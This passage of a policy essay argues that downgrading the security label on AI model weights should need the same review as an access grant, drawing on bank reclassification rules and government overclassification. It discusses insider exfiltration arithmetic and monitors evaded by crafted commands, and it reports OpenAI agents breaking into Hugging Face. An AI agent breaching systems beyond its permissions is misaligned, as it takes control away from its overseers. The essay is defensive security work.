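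Studies that counted any use of the option and looked at larger companies found higher rates. European securities regulators examined 100 large financial companies and found that 61% had reclassified assets in 2008, according to IAS Plus' *CESR's report on reclassification of financial instruments* (2009). The rate was 68% among companies in an index of Europe's largest. The audit firm Mazars looked at only 12 banks and found that 11 had used the option. Mazars' *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* estimates that they reclassified about €300 billion of assets and avoided €13.5 billion in losses.

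The effects of reclassifying assets could last for years. Commerzbank, a large German bank, avoided a loss of about 17% of its equity in 2011 alone, according to an analysis published by the CFA Institute (2013), an association of investment professionals. Two Greek banks would have had to write down their reclassified assets by more than half if they had reported them at fair value.

Some banks had more to gain from reclassification than higher reported profits. In *Fair value reclassifications of financial assets during the financial crisis*, Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2012) found that banks used the option to avoid recognising losses and, ultimately, the costs of supervisory intervention. In a later version, *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis* (2023), they concluded that the relief was short-term and that the option ranked low among the ways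 banks chose to rebuild their capital. Still, it let a bank improve its reported capital without issuing new shares, which would have reduced existing shareholders' control.

Outsiders could measure much of this because the IASB had attached strict disclosure rules to the option. A bank had to publish how much it had moved and, for trading assets moved in rare circumstances, explain why the situation was rare. For as long as it held the assets, it also had to publish their fair value and the gain or loss it would have reported without the move. Banks still benefited, but investors who read the notes could work out what the accounts would have shown otherwise.

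### The current Basel rule on switching books

The Basel Committee, an international group of banking regulators, sets standards for banks' regulatory books, and member countries adopt those standards in their own rules. The 2019 version of its *Boundary between the banking book and the trading book* defined the trading book largely by a bank's "trading intent". Supervisors struggle to check a bank's intent, which the bank can easily revise. The Committee later introduced a more objective boundary to reduce banks' incentive to exploit differences between the books.

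In the current version, the Basel Committee still considers a bank's purpose when it first acquires an asset, but it also lists assets that must go in a particular book and others that belong in the trading book unless the supervisor agrees otherwise. After that, a bank that wants to switch an asset at its own discretion has to meet these conditions:

- **Circumstances:** they must be extraordinary, such as a restructuring that permanently closes a trading desk. A market event, a change in how easily the asset sells or a change of intent is not enough on its own.
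- **Approval:** senior management must approve the switch, and so must the supervisor, in advance.
- **Records:** the bank must document the switch thoroughly, check it against its own policies and disclose it publicly.
- **Permanence:** the bank can't reverse the switch unless the characteristics of the asset change in a way that requires it.
- **No capital benefit:** the bank must calculate its total capital requirement before and immediately after the switch. If the requirement falls, the supervisor adds the difference back as a surcharge.

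An asset can move to the trading book automatically, without the supervisor's approval, if the bank reclassifies it as a trading asset in its accounts. The ban on capital benefits has no exceptions. A bank also can't avoid the conditions by selling the asset from one book to the other at a market price, because that counts as a switch too.

With the €100 million bond, the requirement would fall from €12 million to €8 million, but a €4 million surcharge would keep the total the bank must hold at €12 million. The surcharge shrinks as the bond approaches repayment. It gives a bank that only wants to save capital no reason to apply, and it leaves a bank that is honestly closing a trading desk no worse off. If a switch raises the requirement, the bank has to hold the extra capital.

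A bank could still gain from a well-timed switch because, for simplicity, the Committee doesn't expect supervisors to recalculate the surcharge later. If, a year later, the bond had become riskier and the trading rules would have required €20 million, a bank whose banking-book requirement was still €8 million would hold at most €12 million. This possible gain is one reason to keep the approval requirement as well as the surcharge.

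The Basel conditions on switching are also stricter on paper than the rules in force in some countries. *ISDA IIF Response to ECs Consultation on the Market Risk Prudential Framework*, a submission to the European Commission by two financial trade associations, reported that Canada, Japan and several other countries had gone ahead with the wider package of market-risk rules, while the timing and content of the US rules remained uncertain. With such uneven adoption, it's too early to credit the Basel conditions with a fall in switching.

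### Where the comparison with AI weights is weak

Power companies and banks classified their assets as organisations, mostly to save money or to look healthier. Dana, the insider who relabels heron-31, wants access for herself, and her employer may be worse off as a result. Internal approval is therefore a more promising safeguard at an AI developer than it was at a power company. The power company's managers benefited from a short list, so their signatures proved little, but a colleague on the security team gains nothing when Dana gets an unlogged copy. An AI developer is more like the power companies and banks when it wants the downgrade itself, for example to meet a launch date or avoid the cost of stricter security.

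None of these cases involved a secret change to one label. Power companies were classifying equipment under the standards for the first time, so the evidence concerns omissions more than downgrades. The IASB's 2008 amendment was more like a redefinition because it changed a public rule, and the banks that used it had to report the amounts. NERC could also see that something was wrong by comparing many companies. There are only a few frontier developers, and an industry survey wouldn't reveal a researcher's change to one file.

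The Basel surcharge works because regulators can calculate in euros what a bank gains from a switch and take away the same amount. Relabelling a checkpoint gives people access, which can't be measured in euros. To remove that gain, a developer would have to keep the second approver, the log and the time limit after the label changes, and a researcher with a legitimate reason for the change may want to get rid of those controls. A bank can also hold extra capital for years until a badly classified bond is repaid, but a developer has no similar way to make up for a copy of the weights that somebody has already taken.

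## Whether reclassification should face the same review as an access grant

The developer of heron-31 can count how many people get access to the model and for how long, even though nobody can put a value on that access. By that count, one downgrade in classification can give away far more access than one access grant, which is the main reason to review downgrades at least as strictly as grants.

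### The argument for parity

The argument goes like this:

1. A developer requires a second person's approval for an access grant because anyone who reaches the weights might steal or misuse them.
2. A downgrade can give the same people the same access to the same file.
3. The harm a thief can do with the file doesn't depend on whether the developer changed his permissions or the file's label.
4. A downgrade should therefore need at least the approval that the equivalent grants would have needed.

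If a developer reviews grants but not downgrades, anyone who can edit labels can avoid the review by choosing a downgrade.

Somebody who proposes a downgrade is usually claiming that the file doesn't need protection, and until somebody checks, the developer has only her word for it. That justifies a review, despite the objection that requiring one begs the question because there was nothing to approve if she's right. Some claims are quick to check, such as that a "restricted" file is really a video dataset, since a colleague can open it and look. A claim that heron-31 is no longer dangerous takes longer to check, and the review should allow for that.

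Under parity, a downgrade that opens a file to 400 people needs one decision rather than 400 separate signatures. The people making that decision need the authority to approve all 400 grants and should see the full list of who would gain access. A downgrade needs at least the level of approval that a grant does, because it may remove the log and the time limit, which a grant leaves in place.

### Counting person-hours

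If Dana gets heron-31 for 8 hours, that is 8 person-hours of access. If somebody instead moves the file to a class that 400 staff can open (the 300 researchers and 100 engineers), and a colleague corrects the label 30 days later, that is 400 × 30 × 24 = 288,000 person-hours, or 36,000 times as much.

Counting only working hours, at 8 hours a day for 22 days, gives 70,400 person-hours, which is still 8,800 times as much as Dana's grant. But a script can copy files overnight, so the larger, round-the-clock figure is a fair measure of opportunity.

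The number of people with access is a poor measure of risk. It treats everyone alike, when 400 long-serving employees may be less of a worry than one contractor who has just lost his job. It also ignores what their access lets them do. Sending prompts to the model heron-31 through a narrow interface is much less dangerous than reading its weights.

Most importantly, it doesn't account for whether anyone can keep a copy. The risk jumps once access lasts long enough to copy out the whole file. With outgoing data limited to 10 megabytes a second, someone could take 288 gigabytes in 8 hours, about a seventh of the 2-terabyte file, and the whole file about 13 times in 30 days.

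A developer therefore shouldn't waive review for downgrades below some number of person-hours of access. One person with three days' access has only 72 person-hours, which is enough to take all of heron-31. Person-hours can still help reviewers decide which requests deserve the most attention.

### A review procedure

A workable review could go as follows:

1. The requester identifies the file by its hash, names the class it should move to, and gives a reason that somebody can check, such as a new test result.
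2. Software lists who could use the file before the change and who could use it after, what they could do with it, and which logs and alerts would stop. The list also covers any copies and derivatives that would change class.
3. Two people decide, one who understands the research and one from the security team. Neither is responsible for the file, and neither gains access to it.
4. The system records the request, the comparison and the decision in a place where people who edit labels can't alter them.
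5. The new label expires on a set date, and the old one returns unless somebody renews the change.
6. Every few months, somebody who approved none of the changes checks a random sample of them, along with all of the largest.

The comparison has to list people, because label names can mislead. Microsoft's document-labelling software can require users to give a reason before they lower a file's label. In *Justification not triggered when downgrading between sublabels under same parent label*, a post on the company's user forum, Boofy (2026) asked why users could sometimes skip this step. Another member replied that a move between two sub-labels of the same parent label counts as a sideways move, not a downgrade. That makes sense if the sub-labels only name departments. But if Heron's developer had sub-labels called "restricted weights, core team" and "restricted weights, all research", moving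 heron-31 from the first to the second would open it to hundreds of people without counting as a downgrade.

The rule about approvers is hard to apply when a downgrade benefits a whole department. If the downgrade opens heron-31 to all 300 researchers, every ordinary researcher has an interest in the decision. The developer could seek approval from someone who would gain nothing new because they already use unfiltered models for risk assessments.

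Access is given an expiry date because people are bad at taking it away. Many large companies periodically ask managers to confirm that their staff still need their permissions. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten specialists estimated, on average, that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. It also cites earlier research on a real case in which reviewers revoked 1.2% of permissions. The figures come from different sources and the larger one is an estimate, but the gap is wide. Reviewers often don't know what a permission is for, and revoking one that a colleague needs interrupts work immediately.

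A reclassification with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. Baumer and colleagues tested a related kind of default on 102 participants, mostly students, by preselecting "accept" or "reject" for some of them. The preselected answer significantly changed how they revoked permissions and saved time, but improving the overall quality of their decisions would take more than preselection. Copies made while the file is open need the same expiry date, and an honest correction, such as the relabelled video dataset, should be permanent.

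The sample check is more likely to find a common problem than a rare one. Suppose a developer approves 500 downgrades in a quarter and 10 of them are bad. A random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one bad downgrade. If only one is bad, the chance falls to 10%, so the checker should also review every large change and could add any that look odd. Microsoft (2024) lists downgrading and removing labels among the warning signs in its software for detecting insider risk.

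The same procedure works for a redefinition if the software applies the proposed wording to the whole inventory before anyone adopts it. For "the weights of Heron as customers use it", the software would list 39 checkpoints and 400 names. This check has to come first because changes to a class can spread fast. According to Microsoft's *Create and configure sensitivity labels and their policies*, an edit to a published label reaches its users with no further step, usually within 24 hours, and deleting a label can remove the encryption from some stored documents. In April 2026 Microsoft also planned to start letting administrators override or remove labels automatically in bulk, although the feature is off by default.

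Reviewing reclassification requests doesn't catch copies that someone forgot to list, because nobody files a request for them. The developer still has to scan for those copies. Reviewers also need to consider related requests together, or somebody could move Heron to a weaker class one piece at a time.

### Upgrades at once, downgrades after review

The procedure should apply only to changes that give somebody new access. A developer should let almost anyone on the research or security staff raise a label immediately, and review the change afterwards.

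The reason is that the two mistakes have very different costs. If somebody wrongly raises a label, researchers lose a few days and a colleague puts it right. If somebody wrongly lowers one, a copy may leave, and nobody can put that right. Suppose keeping a harmless checkpoint restricted costs €10,000 in lost time, and losing a dangerous one costs €100 million. Then keeping it restricted is worthwhile if the chance that a downgrade leads to a theft is above 1 in 10,000. (Both costs are invented, and the cost of a stolen model could be far higher.)

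OpenAI did roughly this with Astra when it tightened the model's security before it knew whether the model was Critical. It also applied the principle to its monitoring of AI agents. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't.

Upgrades still need a later check, because people can misuse them too. A manager could restrict a checkpoint to keep safety testers away from it, or just to avoid thinking about who should have access. Someone should confirm or reverse each upgrade within a few days.

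### Inherited classes and batch approval

A copy of heron-31, or a new model made from it, should inherit heron-31's class until a review changes it. US officials follow the same rule when they copy secrets into new documents. In the 2001 fiscal year, ISOO, the office that oversees government secrecy, counted 260,678 original decisions to classify something and 32,760,209 derivative ones, in which officials carried over an existing classification. That is about 126 derivative decisions for each original one.

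Agencies have mostly relied on people to copy the markings, and people often make mistakes. The Defense Department's inspector general found faults such as wrong markings in 70% of the documents he reviewed, according to FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*. A developer can do better, because software creates nearly every checkpoint and can attach the parent's label when it saves the file. But if the developer gives Heron too strict a class, every compressed test copy will inherit it.

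Approvers can agree in advance on a rule for routine cases. For example, they might decide that for the next six months, any spelling checker trained on Heron's output can leave the restricted class if it has fewer than a billion parameters and passes a fixed test for dangerous abilities. They review the rule once, and software applies it to each new file.

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, provides some evidence that people pay more attention to larger decisions. It can ask the user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, but reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just dislike the design, but they suggest that people read the plans.

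People who write rules to save themselves interruptions tend to write them too broadly. By June 2026, about half of the active users in the same data had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect. The security team should therefore write the batch rules, and each rule should specify the kind of file, the people who may open it and an end date.

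### Too many checkpoints to review

A new checkpoint inherits its class without review, so approvers see only requests to move a checkpoint out of its class. No committee could review every checkpoint, since a large developer might save thousands a week.

That reply depends on such requests being rare. Suppose the developer saves 2,000 files a week and staff ask to downgrade 1% of them. If two approvers spend 15 minutes each on every request, review takes 10 hours a week. If staff ask to downgrade 20%, it takes 200 hours, which is full-time work for five people. In that case the objection is correct, and the developer should change the class. Its definition probably covers too much, and the developer should test the harmless kinds of file and release them together.

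### Approvers who stop reading

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people with approval fatigue "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic measured this by paying 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, without running it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

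Two things weaken this evidence a little. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than people with their own code at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which it was making the default for many users in place of these requests. But even if approvers caught bad downgrades at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss more than half of them.

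A second tired approver doesn't help much either. If each catches 13.6% and they work independently, together they catch about 25%. But they may well not work independently, because each will assume the other has read the request.

This objection is mostly right, and it applies to two-party control for access grants as much as to review of downgrades. The practical answer is to send people very few requests and let software handle the rest. In the same study, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the commands it missed. A check on downgrades could be simpler, since it can reject any request that would add readers to a file without citing a test result.

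Software is also vulnerable, because a patient insider can study it. When Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check with commands designed to get past it, the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. An insider who knows that requests need a test result will find one to cite. People should therefore still decide the few downgrades that would open strong models to many readers, and the number of new readers should appear at the top of each request.

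### Over-classification and workarounds

Easy upgrades and slow downgrades will leave too many files in the strict class. The US government has had this problem for decades, although estimates of its size vary widely. *Managing Sensitive Information*, a 2006 report from the Government Accountability Office, cites a former senior Defense Department official who thought that half of the department's information might be over-classified, including material classified at too high a level, such as Top Secret instead of Secret. FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* describes an official audit of documents that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. In the sample, 24% of the withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and another 12% were questionable.

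Other checks found almost no over-classification. In its 1991 report, ISOO found none in 1,461 documents from two military commands. The disagreement must come partly from the lack of a generally accepted definition of over-classification, which FAS also notes. The official's 50% was a personal estimate, and the archive audit covered withdrawals that had already aroused suspicion, so neither is a good guide to what would happen at an AI developer.

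The causes of overclassification are a better guide. A study by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, lists how easy it is to classify a document, officials' fear of the consequences if they fail to protect something, and the lack of accountability for classifying improperly. All three would apply at a developer that let staff raise labels freely and punished them only for setting labels too low.

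People work around rules they find too strict. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. A researcher who has to wait a week for each downgrade may start saving a spare copy under an inconspicuous file name, which is worse than an approved downgrade because nobody else knows about the copy.

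The rules must therefore take this objection into account. The developer should set a deadline for answering requests, perhaps two working days, and publish the average wait internally. It should assign someone to find classes that have grown too large, since otherwise nobody will. It should also offer researchers a good alternative to handling the weights file itself. Anthropic's 2024 list of planned safeguards included "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights".

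### Urgent research

Stricter security slows research down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then went through the affected workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI was rebuilding whole research environments, so a two-day wait for a label would be much less disruptive. Still, a safety team investigating a dangerous behaviour in heron-31 may not be able to wait that long.

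That team needs an access grant. A second person can approve eight hours of access for Dana within minutes, and can do the same for nine colleagues. A downgrade is faster only when the grant system is slow or broken, and then the developer should fix the grant system. OpenAI's approach to the backlog is also worth copying, since it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

In a real emergency, such as a failure of the approval software during an attack, the developer could let the head of security lower a label for 24 hours without anyone else's approval, with an automatic notice to other staff and a full review the next day. An insider could try to stage an emergency, but the notice and review would draw attention to him.

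### What developers disclose about label changes

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on closely related subjects. In May 2025, Anthropic described two-party control for access to weights and special rules for the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. The repository rules include extra reviews for "some changes", cryptographic signatures on every change, and a designated team in charge of each critical part. Claude helps with routine reviews, especially of less sensitive files and of small updates to changes that people have already approved.

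If Anthropic keeps its labels in one of those repositories, a change to heron-31's label might get an extra review. But the company hasn't published where it keeps them or which changes count as "some". It also wrote that it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them. The 2024 list of planned safeguards, which Anthropic described as non-binding, includes data classification, approval by several people for access to weights, and security team review of infrastructure changes, but not review of classification changes.

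The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has a more general test. When Anthropic departs from a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that any lasting change doesn't significantly increase risk. A downgrade that removed two-party control from a strong checkpoint would seem to call for that attempt. However, Anthropic doesn't specify who must make the attempt or require it to happen before the change.

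OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes rules for access to models and weights under their existing labels. It lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI also regularly reviews the controls on who can use internal interfaces to unreleased models, and it "may" monitor and log grants of that access.

Neither company appears to have published a rule for lowering the label on a file of weights. They may well have one internally, because security teams have good reasons not to publish every control, and a company that requires two people to open a file has probably thought about who can relabel it. METR's team inside Anthropic could ask to see any such rule and report whether the people who approve access to weights must also approve a downgrade.
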